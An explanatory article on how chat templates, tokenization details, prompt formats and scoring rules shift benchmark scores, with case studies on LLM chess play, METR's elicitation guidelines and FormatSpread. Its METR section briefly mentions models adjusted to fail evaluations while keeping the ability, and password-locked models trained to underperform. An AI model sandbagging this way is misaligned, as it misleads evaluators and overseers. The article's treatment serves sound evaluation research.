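# How prompt templates and chat formatting change measured AI ability

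## How a question becomes the text a model reads

A large language model is a program that takes in a sequence of text and computes, for every item in its vocabulary, the probability that this item comes next. It writes by picking an item, adding it to the sequence and repeating the calculation. Laboratories, companies and governments measure what a model can do by asking it test questions and counting the right answers. Tables usually present the resulting score as a property of the model, but it also depends on the format, which is everything in the prompt except the content of the question. Someone has to choose the text before and after the question, the labels that mark the speakers, and the form an answer should take. Changing the format can leave accuracy unchanged or move it across most of the scale, and researchers disagree about what such shifts mean.

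A tokenizer, a separate small program, cuts text into pieces called tokens, drawn from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each with its number. Many tokens are whole words with the preceding space attached; others are fragments or single characters. OpenAI's documentation for its downloadable gpt-oss models (2025) lists the numbers for one short answer, "2 + 2 = 4." It takes eight tokens, including 17 for the digit 2, 659 for a plus sign with a space before it, 220 for a lone space, and 13 for the full stop. The model receives only these numbers, so two prompts that look the same on a screen can be different inputs. This causes several of the faults described below.

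Developers first train a model on an enormous body of text to predict the next token, which yields a base model. When given a question, a base model continues the text, perhaps with an answer, or perhaps with more questions, as in an exam paper. The developers then train it further on conversations in which an assistant answers requests. This produces an instruction-tuned model, the kind used in chat products. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide from the company that hosts the largest repository of downloadable models, stresses that an instruction-tuned model still only continues a sequence of tokens. The conversation therefore has to be converted into a single string before the model can continue it.

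A model reads a conversation as one string of text, so developers reserve special tokens to mark where a text, a turn, a role or a stretch of reasoning starts or ends. The model learns what these tokens mean only through training. According to the *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), the developers gave their new chat and reasoning tokens random internal representations and left those unchanged until a late stage of training. The smaller model tolerated this, but in the larger one the mismatch with ordinary tokens destabilised training. The developers had to start each new token from the average representation of the text fragments that spell it, then run 100 warm-up steps with most of the network frozen.

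Programmers who use a chat model rarely type the markers. They supply a list of messages, each with a role (user, assistant or system) and content, and a chat template turns the list into a single string in the format the developers used to train the model. The template is a short program in a templating language named Jinja, and it comes with the tokenizer. The template for ChatML, a layout that OpenAI created and many open models copied, fits on one line. For each message, it prints a start-of-message marker, the role, a line break, the content, an end-of-message marker and another line break. Other templates format messages differently. Hugging Face compares two chat models built on the same base model: Mistral-7B-Instruct's template encloses the user's words in a pair of instruction markers, while Zephyr-7B's puts a role marker before each message.

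A common standard for chat formats would save everyone trouble. Hugging Face's *Chat Templates* (2023), the post that introduced the Jinja scheme, calls this an excellent idea that came too late, because several important models already had their own formats. Secrecy has been another obstacle. OpenAI documented ChatML in March 2023 but announced five months later that it would stop documenting changes, according to a piece in the newsletter asimovaddendum, also titled *Chat Templates*. OpenAI published the gpt-oss format in August 2025, when Anthropic and other leading developers still disclosed nothing about theirs.

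The system prompt is text placed before the user's message that sets the model's role and rules, such as "answer concisely". People often confuse it with the template. Sebastian Raschka, who writes guides to training language models, describes the system prompt as content and the template as what determines how to encode content. Editing the template may therefore change every message boundary, not just one instruction. Templates can also carry content of their own, so an evaluator who types one line may send the model several. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3's Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) reports that Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models came with a default system prompt stating the model's name and maker, which Qwen 3 dropped. In the gpt-oss format, what a programmer thinks of as the system prompt goes under a separate "developer" role, while the actual system message holds a fixed statement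 of identity, a knowledge cutoff, the current date and a reasoning level.

After the user's turn, most templates add the marker that opens the assistant's turn, which makes a reply the most likely continuation. A tester can also use prefilling, which means writing the first words of the reply so that the model has to continue from them.

Reasoning models write out their working before they answer and enclose it in a pair of tags. Either the template or the model supplies the opening tag. The template of QwQ, an earlier reasoning model from the Qwen team, puts it straight after the assistant marker, so every reply begins inside the working. Qwen 3's template normally leaves the model to write it. When the user turns reasoning off, Qwen 3's template writes both tags with nothing between them, and the model continues after the closing tag.

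### One question, four renderings

Take the question "What is 2 + 2?" and render it four ways.

| Rendering | What the model receives, in order | What should come next |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Plain text | "Question: What is 2 + 2?", a line break, "Answer:" | A space and "4" |
| (b) ChatML-style turn | Start-of-message marker, "user", a line break, "What is 2 + 2?", end-of-message marker, a line break, start-of-message marker, "assistant", a line break | A reply of any length, then an end-of-message marker |
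| (c) Reasoning template | All of (b), then the tag that opens a reasoning stretch and a line break | Working, a closing tag, a reply, an end-of-message marker |
| (d) Four options | "Question: What is 2 + 2?", then "A. 3", "B. 4", "C. 5" and "D. 22" on lines of their own, then "Answer:" | A space and "B" |

Rendering (a) has no speaker labels and no special tokens except perhaps one at the start, and a base model can continue it as well as a chat model can. The word "Answer:" is the only cue that an answer should follow. Nothing in the text makes the model stop after the 4, and a base model may well write another question, so the test software has to cut the output at a preset string such as a line break.

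In (b), the assistant marker signals that an answer should come next. The wording doesn't specify a length, so "4", "2 + 2 = 4." and a paragraph on addition would all be natural replies. The model has learned to end its turn with another marker, which signals the software to stop generating text. Most of the string is meaningless to a base model that was not trained on these markers.

Rendering (c) differs from (b) by a single tag at the end, but that tag changes where the answer appears. The first token after the prompt is now part of the model's working, and the 4 comes later, possibly by thousands of tokens on a hard question. Anyone who looks for the answer right after the prompt will find the start of the working instead.

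The task changes in (d) to a forced choice, where the model must pick one of a few listed options and the right response is a letter. A model that can add still has to connect the value 4 with the label B. But the list also lets it rule out wrong options, and guessing alone earns a quarter of the marks on average.

Layout and template are independent, so a tester can also put the four-option text inside the user's turn of (b) or (c). Two layouts and three ways of wrapping them make six possible prompts for the same sum. Adding a system prompt or an answer scaffold, the part of a test prompt that specifies the form of the answer ("reply with one letter"), creates more.

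### How the software decides what the answer was

Under log-likelihood scoring the model writes nothing. The software takes each option in turn, places it after the prompt and computes how probable the model makes it:

log P(option | prompt) = Σ log P(tokenᵢ | prompt, earlier tokens of the option)

The option with the highest total counts as the answer. When the options are single letters, each total has only one term, so the software just compares the probabilities of A, B, C and D at the next position. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a study of this procedure, calls it one of the most common methods for multiple-choice tests, largely because it is automatic and requires few resources. It needs a closed list of options, a prompt that ends exactly where the answer begins, and access to the model's probabilities. Rendering (d) fits this method perfectly, and rendering (a) fits if the tester supplies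 candidate answers. Rendering (c) hardly fits, because the first word after the opening tag is part of the working.

The comparison also covers only the listed options. If a mangled prompt leads the model to put nearly all its probability on something else, the most probable of the four options still counts as its answer and is included in the average, however tiny that probability is. A broken format therefore pulls the score toward 25 percent, which makes it look the same as a weak model. In *Mind the Gap*, for example, GPT Neo 2.7B, a small older model, got 23.65 percent on MMLU, a four-option exam covering 57 subjects.

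Answer extraction lets the model write freely, then applies a rule, typically a search pattern, to find the final answer in the text. *Concepts & Architecture*, which documents the research group EleutherAI's widely used lm-evaluation-harness, lists such patterns among the "filters" that process a response before scoring. All four renderings can work with extraction if the answer appears in a form the rule can match. A correct answer in an unexpected form counts as wrong, so a score under extraction can fall to zero. Testers add scaffolds to prevent this. DeepSeek, for example, recommends telling its R1 reasoning models to reason step by step and to put the final answer to a mathematical problem in a box command.

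The remaining method uses a second language model, called an LLM judge, to grade free text, meaning an answer in the model's own words. The judge can grade an answer in any layout and needs no scaffold, which suits (b) and (c), but it makes mistakes of its own. *Lessons from the Trenches* (2024), a paper on evaluation practice, says that model-based grading has known flaws and reproducibility problems, and presents multiple choice as the most common way to avoid free text. Scoring method and format therefore tend to change together, and a comparison that seems to vary only one has often varied both.

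### Faults that raise no error

A program that sends a badly rendered prompt gets fluent text back instead of crashing. Hugging Face's 2023 post calls the wrong chat format a "silent error" because the model performs worse and the cause is hard to find.

The most ordinary case is a doubled start token. Many tokenizers put a start-of-text token before whatever they process, and many chat templates add one as well, so a programmer who renders the conversation to text and then tokenizes it gets two. In *duplicated bos_token when using apply_chat_template with Tokenizer*, irvingjr posted a few lines of ordinary code that do this. Some software prints a warning. The forum post *about bos token* reproduces one, which states that the final prompt now starts with two such tokens and includes the question of whether the user wants that, but the program adds the second token anyway.

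The harm from a duplicate start token is less certain. In *Knowledge Packs*, Pustovit (2026) rendered the system and user parts of a prompt in separate calls to Llama-3.1-8B's template, which inserted a second start token and an empty system header. Accuracy on questions that need facts from several passages fell by 1.5 points, compared with 5.5 points when the template was left out. The model was tested on 200 questions, so the 1.5-point drop amounts to three questions, and the test doesn't separate the effect of the extra token from that of the empty header.

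A missing start token can be far worse. In *Gemma-2-9B-it scores*, the user saishf pointed out that Google's Gemma 2 scored suspiciously low on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking that Hugging Face ran. It scored below a rival that it narrowly beat on the same test on another site. Someone else noticed that it scored zero in mathematics. The maintainers found that the most likely cause was their copy of the evaluation software, which lacked a recent patch that puts a start token before every Gemma 2 prompt, and they ran the tests again.

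*What Makes Position Zero Special?* (2026) suggests that the start token is not important in itself. The paper compared models trained with and without one and found little difference (59.1 against 59.0 percent on HellaSwag, a test of sentence completion, after the longer training run). It also reports that open models follow no consistent practice. Either convention works, but departing from the one a model was trained on can hurt its performance.

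If the assistant marker is missing, the prompt ends with the user's turn, and the model may be most likely to continue that turn. Raschka lists the symptoms of mismatched templates: the model echoes the user, writes both sides of the conversation, leaks role markers or stops in the wrong place. After "What is 2 + 2?" it might add "And what is 3 + 5?", and an extraction rule that takes the last number in the output would record 5 as the answer. Some formats have no assistant marker, so its absence is not always an error, and a quick look at the prompt isn't enough to tell.

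A stray space at the end of a prompt causes the same problem as an unfinished word. *Are you going to finish that?* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the prompt ends in "natural language processin". The only sensible next letter is g, but a small Llama model gives it a probability of 0.002. In the training text, the word "processing" after a space was always a single token, so a split into " process" and "in" is statistical evidence that the word is not "processing". A space at the end of a prompt has a similar effect because English tokens usually include the space before the word. If the prompt already ends in a space, every token that begins with one is out of place.

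In rendering (d), if the prompt ends at "Answer:", the natural next token is a space and B together. If it ends with a trailing space, as in "Answer: ", the software must score a bare B, which is a different token. *Mind the Gap* compared the two conventions on 15 models and found that every one was more accurate on MMLU with the space inside the answer token, though the gain was not statistically significant for two of them. Llama 3.1 8B rose from 61.47 to 63.93 percent. The largest shift was more than 11 points, on HellaSwag, for Qwen 2.5 72B, the biggest model in the set. Qwen 2.5 72B also replaced Llama 3.1 70B Instruct in first place on MMLU. When Llama 3.1 8B reasoned step by step before answering, the gap shrank to half a point, which is within chance. Published papers and common evaluation tools are split between the two conventions.

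A model's reasoning block can be left empty by accident. In *Update README.md*, the contributor msr2000 added a warning to DeepSeek's R1 documentation that on some queries the models produce an opening tag and a closing tag with nothing between them, which can hurt performance. The documentation recommends that users force each reply to begin with the opening tag. Qwen 3's template inserts the same empty pair on purpose to turn reasoning off. Prefilling, in which a tester supplies the first words of the answer, can have a similar effect unintentionally, because, as Hugging Face notes, the template closes the reasoning block before the model has written anything in it.

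Other tag faults arise after the model has finished. When the template puts the opening tag in the prompt, the output usually lacks it, as the documentation for one parser in vLLM, a program for serving models, points out. A parser that requires the tag will then mistake the model's reasoning for its answer. A length limit can also cut the reply off before the closing tag, leaving no answer to extract. NVIDIA's *Remove Reasoning Traces* describes counters for responses that started reasoning and never finished, which a tester can use to distinguish replies cut off by the length limit from wrong answers.

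### The template switch and the delimiter

EleutherAI's harness leaves the chat template off unless the user turns it on, according to EleutherAI's *Entry Points*. If the template is off and the model's name or settings contain "inst" or "chat", the code prints a warning and then runs the test anyway. The names of the chat models Gemma-2-9b-it and zephyr-7b-beta contain neither string, so a user who forgot to turn on the template would get no warning for either.

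Turning on the chat template does more than add markers. By default, the harness puts one space between question and answer as a delimiter, according to EleutherAI's *Task Configuration Reference*. EleutherAI's *Chat Templates* explains that turning the template on sets the delimiter to nothing, to keep the two from interfering. This is sensible, since a chat reply normally starts right after the assistant marker with no space, but it means that the scored token typically changes from "space and B" to a bare "B" when the markers appear. Any solved examples before the real question also change from one block of text to a series of user and assistant turns, unless the tester sets a further option. If the template has a default system prompt, that is added too. When a tester runs a benchmark with the template off and then on, and reports the difference as the effect of the chat template, that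 difference includes the effects of all these changes.

EleutherAI's *prompt formats* shows that one word on the command line lets a user run the same dataset as a lettered multiple-choice test, a comparison of candidate completions or a generation task. The harness rewrites the prompt, delimiters and scoring to match. Log-likelihood tests need an interface that accepts a raw string and returns probabilities, so the harness does not support them on interfaces that take a list of messages, the kind most people use to reach closed commercial models. For reasoning models, EleutherAI's *lm-eval v0.4.9.1 Release Notes* (2025) announced a setting that specifies the tag marking the end of the model's reasoning, so that the software can remove the reasoning before scoring the rest.

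If a model's accuracy drops by ten points after someone changes the markers, the instructions or a space, while every question stays the same, the size of the drop does not show the cause. The new format may have hidden an ability the model has. When Gemma 2 scored zero in mathematics because the prompt lacked a start token, nobody concluded that it could not do mathematics, and the maintainers fixed the prompt and ran the test again. The drop may also show a real limitation, because a model that can do a task only in certain formats will fail some of the people who use it. Or the model's answers may have hardly changed, but the scoring rule no longer matches them, in which case the drop reflects the rule and not the model.

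## The view that the wrong format hides ability the model has

The maintainers who fixed Gemma 2's prompts attributed its score of zero in mathematics to the prompt. Some researchers extend that reasoning to low scores in general. They argue that a failure shows only that one prompt did not bring out the ability, because the model may succeed under a format nobody has tried. A success is much stronger evidence. A model that plays a whole game of chess without an illegal move must have some way of working out which moves are legal, even if it makes illegal moves in a hundred games under other prompts.

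The argument fits in one line. Let acc(f) be a model's accuracy under format f, measured on enough questions that luck plays no part. For whichever format f₀ a tester happens to use,

acc(f₀) ≤ the maximum of acc(f) over all reasonable formats f

The left-hand side is the score in a published table, and the right-hand side is what these researchers want to know. A score is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do. Researchers tighten the bound through elicitation, the search for prompts and settings under which a model shows the most ability. The maximum covers only "reasonable" prompts because a prompt that contains the answers would push it to 100 percent.

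People who test models for dangerous abilities have a practical reason to take this view. In its guidelines, METR (2024), a nonprofit that runs such tests, asks evaluators to estimate what a model could do after a plausible amount of further work, including better prompts, better tools and extra training. Many people will try many approaches on a widely used model, and someone who steals or downloads a model can modify it. A developer could also have adjusted the model to fail the test while keeping most of the underlying ability. In each case, a low score under the evaluator's first prompt would be falsely reassuring. METR therefore tells evaluators who have several versions of a model, or of the software around it, to use the one that performs best.

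Under the guidelines, evaluators can discount only some failures. METR calls a failure "spurious" when a small fix removes it, the same fix works on practically any task, and the cause has little to do with ability. Its examples include software that accidentally cuts off the task instructions and a model that doesn't follow simple formatting. Evaluators may fix the problem and repeat the run, or count the run as a success. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept or trouble using information from earlier in the text, have no obvious fix. METR also has a middle category, "tradeoffs", for failures where a fix that helps on one kind of task could hurt on another. METR describes the guidelines as informed guesswork, and when it published them it had not yet used them in a full evaluation.

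*Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a checklist for AI companies, also tells evaluators to read transcripts for spurious failures and fix them. It recommends allowing many attempts at a task when that is relevant to the threat. This raises scores further, but the scores no longer measure accuracy on a single try.

### The chess case, 2023 to 2024

Chess is a good test of this view because a program can check every move, so no grader has to interpret the answers. In September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It was trained to follow instructions, but programmers used it as a completion model, sending it raw text to continue, with no chat template. Carlini (2023), in *Playing chess with large language models*, gave it games in PGN, the notation players use to publish games. A PGN file starts with header lines for the players, their ratings and the result, then lists the moves,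 as in "1. e4 e5 2." To choose a move, the model only had to continue the text. Carlini's header named Garry Kasparov and Magnus Carlsen as the players. He suspected that this made little difference, but he didn't test it.

The model beat him, though he plays only casually. Over a few thousand moves it never made an illegal one, whereas GPT-4, a generally stronger chat model, couldn't finish a game against him without making several. Other players estimated its strength at about 1800 Elo. Elo is a rating scale on which a 400-point advantage means an expected score of about 91 percent. A rating of 1800 is the level of a strong club player, and grandmasters start around 2500. In *Debunking the Chessboard*, Mathieu Acher ran hundreds of games between GPT models and chess engines and estimated a similar rating, about 1750, but found illegal moves in 16 percent of games. A model that makes 60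 moves per game, 0.3 percent of them illegal, will make an illegal move in about one game in six.

OpenAI's chat models of the same generation looked far worse at chess, at least until someone changed the prompt. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* describes a handful of games with ChatGPT-3.5. When asked to play in an ordinary conversational way, the model could no longer find a legal move by move 8 of one game and move 14 of another. A different prompt cast it as a grandmaster, gave it the full list of moves before each turn, and told it to reply with only a move. It then played legally for 20 to 30 moves, at roughly 1000 Elo, and checkmated the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish on move 22. The new prompt differed in several ways, so the games don't show which changes mattered.

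Larger samples show the same pattern. On positions from several thousand games, the chat model gpt-3.5-turbo made illegal moves about 5 percent of the time under its best prompt and a little over 25 percent under its worst. The completion model's rate was about 0.25 percent as Black and 0.1 percent as White. Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, evened out the differences between wordings of the system prompt. But versions that received the game one move at a time, as alternating user and assistant messages, still made more illegal moves than versions that received the whole record in one block. The fine-tuning may have been too light to be conclusive. Still, someone who had tuned only a move-by-move version would have underestimated the model, even after putting in more effort than most testers do.

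In November 2024 the blogger Dynomight set 13 language models against Stockfish at its lowest difficulty. According to *Rauno's Shortform*, gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct played far better than any of the others. *Practical consequences of tokenization details* (Cook, 2025) quotes Dynomight's remark that the open models played "much, much worse" if the prompt ended with a space after the move number. The likely cause is the same as with the multiple-choice letters. Carlini knew to leave the space off, but this once caused a different problem. His colleague castled kingside, which PGN writes as "O-O", and the model added "-O", changing the colleague's move to "O-O-O", or castling queenside.

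A week later Dynomight offered a partial explanation, which Willison (2024) summarizes in *OK, I can partly explain the LLM chess weirdness now*. Presenting the game as a chat conversation makes the moves much worse, but better prompting can recover most of the loss. The two changes that helped the chat model GPT-4o most were including three examples of an input and a valid reply, and having the model write out all the moves so far before adding its own. The second change puts a plain game record directly before the next move, much as in a PGN file. With prompts of this kind, GPT-4o played almost as well as gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct. It never quite matched that model, with or without fine-tuning, according to Best of AI's 2024 digest of the post, which has the same title.

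GPT-4o did badly in another format. Saplin built an early version of the test that became *LLM Chess* (2025), in which models played Black against a program that picks legal moves at random. Each turn was a short dialogue in which the model could ask for the board and a list of legal moves before moving, but it never saw the moves already played. No language model won any of its 30 games, and most of the draws came from games that reached the 200-move limit. Saplin concluded that language models "cannot actually play chess", but also wondered whether they would improve if they had the whole log of the game. Dynomight's results suggest that GPT-4o would have. The dialogue provided a drawn board and a list of legal moves, which a PGN prompt does not, but it left out the move history, the only part that would have resembled the game records from which models learn chess.

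This episode is hard to place in METR's categories. Losing track of earlier moves looks like a "real" failure, since METR lists trouble using earlier information as an example. But Dynomight found a one-line prompt instruction that largely fixed it. Because METR defines real failures partly by the absence of an obvious fix, a failure can stop counting as real once someone thinks of a fix.

### Rival explanations

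The gap in chess performance between gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct and the chat models doesn't by itself show that a chat template hides ability. Rauno lists four explanations that Dynomight initially proposed: instruction tuning destroys a skill that large base models have, OpenAI trained this one model on more chess, some architectures suit chess better, or different kinds of training data compete.

GPT-4o's recovery is evidence that training didn't destroy the skill, at least in that model, because a prompt can't restore an erased skill. But GPT-4o didn't catch up completely. Training may have weakened the skill, or there may be a better prompt that Dynomight didn't find, and we can't tell which from the lower-bound argument. A later section covers whether chat training weakens skills more generally.

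Results from other companies' models are evidence against the template as a general explanation for poor chess play. Rauno points out that the gap between base and chat models is much smaller in other families. If templates were hiding chess ability in all models, the base versions, which need no template, should have played well, but they didn't. Willison added in 2024 that no model from outside OpenAI had yet shown any talent for the game.

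Chat models also differ greatly among themselves. *How well can LLMs solve chess puzzles?* (2024) gave each model the same 1,000 puzzles, with the board described in a short line of text:

| Chat model | Puzzles solved | Illegal moves |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.1% | 12.7% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 16.3% |
| GPT-4 | 19.5% | 18.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 7.2% | 46.4% |

All four models use a chat template, so merely having one can't explain a sevenfold difference between GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus. Training data is a more plausible explanation. Willison cites a December 2023 paper in which OpenAI disclosed that GPT-4's pretraining data included chess games in PGN, and only games between players rated 1800 or higher. That rating is close enough to gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct's playing strength to suggest a connection, but the disclosure concerns GPT-4, and other companies have not published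 comparable details. Architecture is a less plausible explanation, since ordinary transformers, the type of network behind all these models, have reached grandmaster ratings in fast online chess after training on chess alone.

Format can matter even for a chess-only model with no chat template. Prince describes ChessGPT, a small transformer that learned from about 16 million PGN games, one character at a time. In those games, a plus sign follows every move that gives check. When experimenters left out the sign, the model had nearly a 40 percent chance of predicting an illegal move, even though a reader could work out the check from the moves alone. The errors came from text that differed from the training data, and a chat template is one thing that can introduce such a difference.

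In a related experiment, Carlini found that the model solved only half as many puzzles when he replaced each position's history with a legal but absurd sequence of moves that ended in the same position. The absurd moves may have led the model to continue as weak players would, in which case the skill was intact and the prompt hid it. The model's opening play gives some support for this. When White brought the king out on move 2, a bad move played as a joke, the model as Black did the same. Alternatively, the strange sequence may have made the model track the board less accurately, in which case its skill does depend on familiar games.

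The rate of illegal moves could help separate these two readings, since weak players mostly make bad moves that are legal. Carlini's figure doesn't help because it counts illegal and merely wrong moves together as failures. A commenter on Dynomight's second post, tromp, proposed a suitable experiment: ask the model for a move in each of 1,000 random legal positions, unlike anything in its training data, and count the illegal replies.

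The evidence supports the claim that chat formats hide chess ability for OpenAI's models, but not for language models in general. OpenAI's models had learned a lot of chess from game records, and prompts that looked less like those records hid much of that ability. Most other models of the time had little chess ability to begin with.

### How models played in 2025 and 2026

The models in these experiments are now old, and their successors have not become strong players. Kaggle, a platform for data-science competitions, held a three-day chess exhibition between leading language models in August 2025. The Spectator called the standard of play woeful, though most games ended in checkmate rather than disqualification for illegal moves. In December 2025, *LLM Chess*, which had by then tested more than 50 models, still found that many struggled to finish games or to beat the random player consistently.

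The most recent ratings come from *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote in July 2026 from the figures on a public leaderboard. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro led with 1149 Elo, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with 1119. The drop from the 1750 of 2023 does not show that models have got worse, because ratings from different pools of players are not comparable, according to the notes to the *LLM Chess* leaderboard. A model's rating also depends on the prompt that the leaderboard uses.

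Models still make illegal moves, and these are easier to compare. *ChessBench* gives each model a coherence score, the share of its moves that are legal multiplied by the share of its games with no illegal moves. GPT-5.4 had the best score, 0.915, so at most 8.5 percent of its games contained an illegal move. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.764, which allows for up to 23.6 percent. If the wrong format hides ability, these scores are also lower bounds, and a search like Dynomight's might raise them.

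### Revealing an ability or supplying it

A prompt can also raise a score by doing part of the task for the model. *ChessBench* reports that Claude Opus made legal moves 8 percent of the time unaided and 73 percent of the time when it received a list of the legal moves. A program that picked from the list at random would make legal moves 100 percent of the time. The 73 percent therefore shows that the model can usually copy an item from a list, which it could do without knowing how the pieces move. It does not confirm the summary's claim that working out legality was the obstacle. Saplin also worried that the list in his own test might turn the game into "simple instruction following".

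Queen, a chess-playing language model released by Princeton researchers in October 2026, is a more extreme case. It plays at 2697 Elo, above the usual grandmaster level, and explains its moves in words. It also contains a board-reading network from the chess engine Leela Chess Zero, which rates 2987 alone. Novaknown's *Princeton's Grandmaster Chess 'Language Model' Rates 514 Elo* (2026) reports that without that network, the language model rates 514 and lost all 32 of its games. Putting an engine's judgment into words is an achievement, but Leela's network added chess ability rather than revealing grandmaster-level ability the language model already had.

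A long search over prompts can supply answers without anyone intending it. Dynomight compared the hunt for good chess prompts to "a search for spells", and if a searcher tries enough prompts, some will seem to work by luck. Suppose a model knows nothing about a subject and guesses on 20 yes-or-no questions, and that each new wording of the prompt produces a fresh set of guesses. The chance of 17 or more right answers under any one wording is about 0.13 percent. After 1,000 wordings, the chance that at least one has reached 17 is 72 percent. That prompt would seem to show an accuracy of at least 85 percent, but the searcher would only have used the answer key to pick out a lucky set of guesses. The lower-bound argument fails here because it depends on accuracies being free of luck, and the highest of many noisy scores tends to lie above the true maximum.

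Defenders of elicitation can answer this objection well by searching for prompts on one set of questions and scoring them on another. On 20 fresh questions, the lucky prompt would average 10. Under METR's guidelines, evaluators improve prompts and tools on a development set, then run a separate test set. METR treats a much higher score on the development set as a warning that the prompts fit those particular tasks too closely. Choosing the prompt before anyone sees the test questions has the same effect, because its author can't include answers to questions they have never seen. The chess prompts do well by this standard. Dynomight used the same three examples and the same instruction to repeat the game for every position, and these can't supply a good move in a new middlegame.

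Held-out questions don't catch every kind of help. The list of legal moves would pass, since a program computes it afresh for each position, and so would Queen. To catch these, a tester has to measure what the helper contributes, either by scoring it alone, as with the random choice from the list, or by removing it, as in the Queen figures.

The instruction to repeat the moves is a harder case. It adds no information, because every move is already in the prompt. But in the discussion where tromp commented, another reader objected that repeating the game gives the model more time and space to think, so the improvement may come from extra computation and not from a familiar layout. The model still does this computation itself, so it is reasonable to say that GPT-4o could play chess. But how well it played after writing out the whole game is a separate measurement from how well it played when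 it had to answer at once. Anyone comparing it fairly with gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, which did not need to repeat the moves, should state this difference. Dynomight did not test the obvious control, in which the model writes the same amount of irrelevant text before it moves.

METR's procedure lets evaluators repair spurious failures on the test set as well as on the development set, or count them as successes, but evaluators have to judge which failures are spurious. METR acknowledges that the approach may overestimate a model's ability if they misjudge. Its guidelines suggest that another party review the transcripts, and that evaluators try the procedure on a "password-locked" model, which its developers have trained to perform badly unless the prompt contains a password. The developers know that the model has the ability, so the trial shows whether the procedure can find it. Running the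 same procedure on a model known to lack the ability would show how much of the improvement comes from the procedure itself.

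## The view that sensitivity to format is a weakness of the model

On this view, nobody can depend on an ability that a change in punctuation can remove. METR's evaluators search for good prompts because they want to know the most a model could do, but most users never search. They type a question as it occurs to them, or paste in an email, a table or a block of code, and take the first reply. Software that calls a model often does much the same, inserting whatever text arrives into a fixed prompt. If a model can do a task in one layout but not in another, some users get wrong answers, and they can't tell from the fluent reply that a different layout would have worked.

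People who hold this view can accept the lower-bound argument. Suppose model A scores 90 percent under its best format and 50 percent under its worst, while model B scores 80 percent under all of them. A has the higher maximum acc(f), but B is safer for someone who can't choose the format or doesn't know they can. Even with the same scores, the two camps can disagree about whether the maximum, the average or the minimum should be called the model's ability.

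This view still needs evidence that models perform worse with some formats that a sensible person might choose. A missing start token proves little, since that is a fault in the tester's software.

### FormatSpread, 2023

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) used a tool named FormatSpread to find a gap of 76 accuracy points between two equivalent formats for Meta's LLaMA-2-13B. Later papers often repeat this figure.

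FormatSpread generates prompt formats from a set of rules called a grammar. The basic unit is a field, which consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon and a space, and a slot for the text. A joining string, such as a line break or a pair of vertical bars, connects one field to the next. For lists of options, the grammar also covers the numbering (such as letters or Roman numerals) and the brackets around it. The tool varies a task's original format by changing the separators, joining strings, numbering and descriptor casing, but it never replaces a descriptor with a synonym.

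Further rules keep the resulting formats natural. A separator can contain a line break only if line breaks also divide the fields. Two separators that match in the original must change together. If the options change from letters to numerals, the instruction that mentions them changes too. Sclar and colleagues wanted to cover formats that an ordinary user might choose without trying to make the model fail. They also kept the same solved examples in the prompt, in the same order, throughout.

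The tool then draws n formats p₁ to pₙ at random and compares the model's accuracy under each on the same task. The format spread is the highest accuracy minus the lowest:

spread = max acc(pᵢ) − min acc(pᵢ)

Running hundreds of formats on every question would take a lot of compute, so FormatSpread uses early results to choose which formats to test further. It keeps an estimate of each format's accuracy and of how uncertain that estimate is. To find the best format, it draws one plausible accuracy for each format in every round, then tests the format with the highest draw on the next small batch of questions. Promising formats therefore get more trials. This search uses half the trials, and the other half go to finding the worst format. With 320 formats and 51,200 trials, the accuracy gap between the two formats it chose was within one point of the true spread, while splitting the trials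 evenly, at 160 questions per format, came within four points.

Across 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, with ten formats each, the median spread in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points. On a fifth of the tasks, the spread was at least 15 points in every LLaMA-2 setting. Larger models, extra solved examples and instruction tuning did not eliminate the spread. When the search covered 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B had a median spread of 17.1 points and a maximum of 87.6, higher than the widely cited 76. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 had a median of 6.4 and a maximum of 56.2, though under a different scoring rule.

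In one task, the model sorts a short passage into one of four types of stereotype. Accuracy was 4.3 percent with a colon after "passage" and "answer", and 82.6 percent without the colons. The lower score is well below the 25 percent expected from random guessing, which suggests that the colons pushed the model toward wrong labels rather than just making it unsure. But some researchers argue that the scoring rule creates much of a gap like this.

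Users would have trouble learning which formats to avoid. Sclar and colleagues took chains of three formats, each one small edit away from the last, and checked whether accuracy rose or fell steadily along the chain. It did in about 33 percent of cases, the rate expected from a random order. The formats that suited one model were also a poor guide to what suited another. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one format, the other led by at least two points under a second format 14 percent of the time. In three quarters of those reversals, both leads were statistically significant. However, Sclar and colleagues acknowledge that a company building a product around one model can reasonably choose a single format that works, because it controls the prompt.

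### Why the spread depends on the test

The spread between the best and worst scores depends on how many formats the tester tried and how many questions they asked in each. If four formats score 71, 68, 74 and 70 percent, the spread is 6 points. If a fifth scores 55 percent, the spread grows to 19 points. Adding a sixth can widen the spread but can't narrow it.

If one format in 50 makes the model fail badly, a random sample of 10 formats has an 18 percent chance of including such a format. The chance rises to 33 percent with 20 formats and 87 percent with 100. Two careful laboratories could therefore publish very different spreads for the same model. Sclar and colleagues calculated that going from 10 to 20 formats would widen the spread by five points or more on about 17 percent of their tasks.

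Luck widens it too. Imagine a model that always answers 60 percent of the questions correctly, always gets 20 percent wrong, and is on the borderline for the remaining 20 percent, where every change of format amounts to a new coin toss. Its true accuracy is 70 percent under every format, so no format is better than any other. A tester would still measure a spread, on average about this large:

| Formats tried | Spread with 100 questions | Spread with 1,000 questions |
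|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.5 points | 0.8 points |
| 10 | 6.8 points | 2.2 points |
| 20 | 8.2 points | 2.6 points |
| 100 | 10.9 points | 3.5 points |

Four times as many questions cut this part of the spread in half.

Chance can't explain the FormatSpread results. Each task had 1,000 questions, so even if every answer under every format were an independent coin toss, the best and worst of ten formats would differ by only about five points. The median spread was 7.5 points and the largest was 76.

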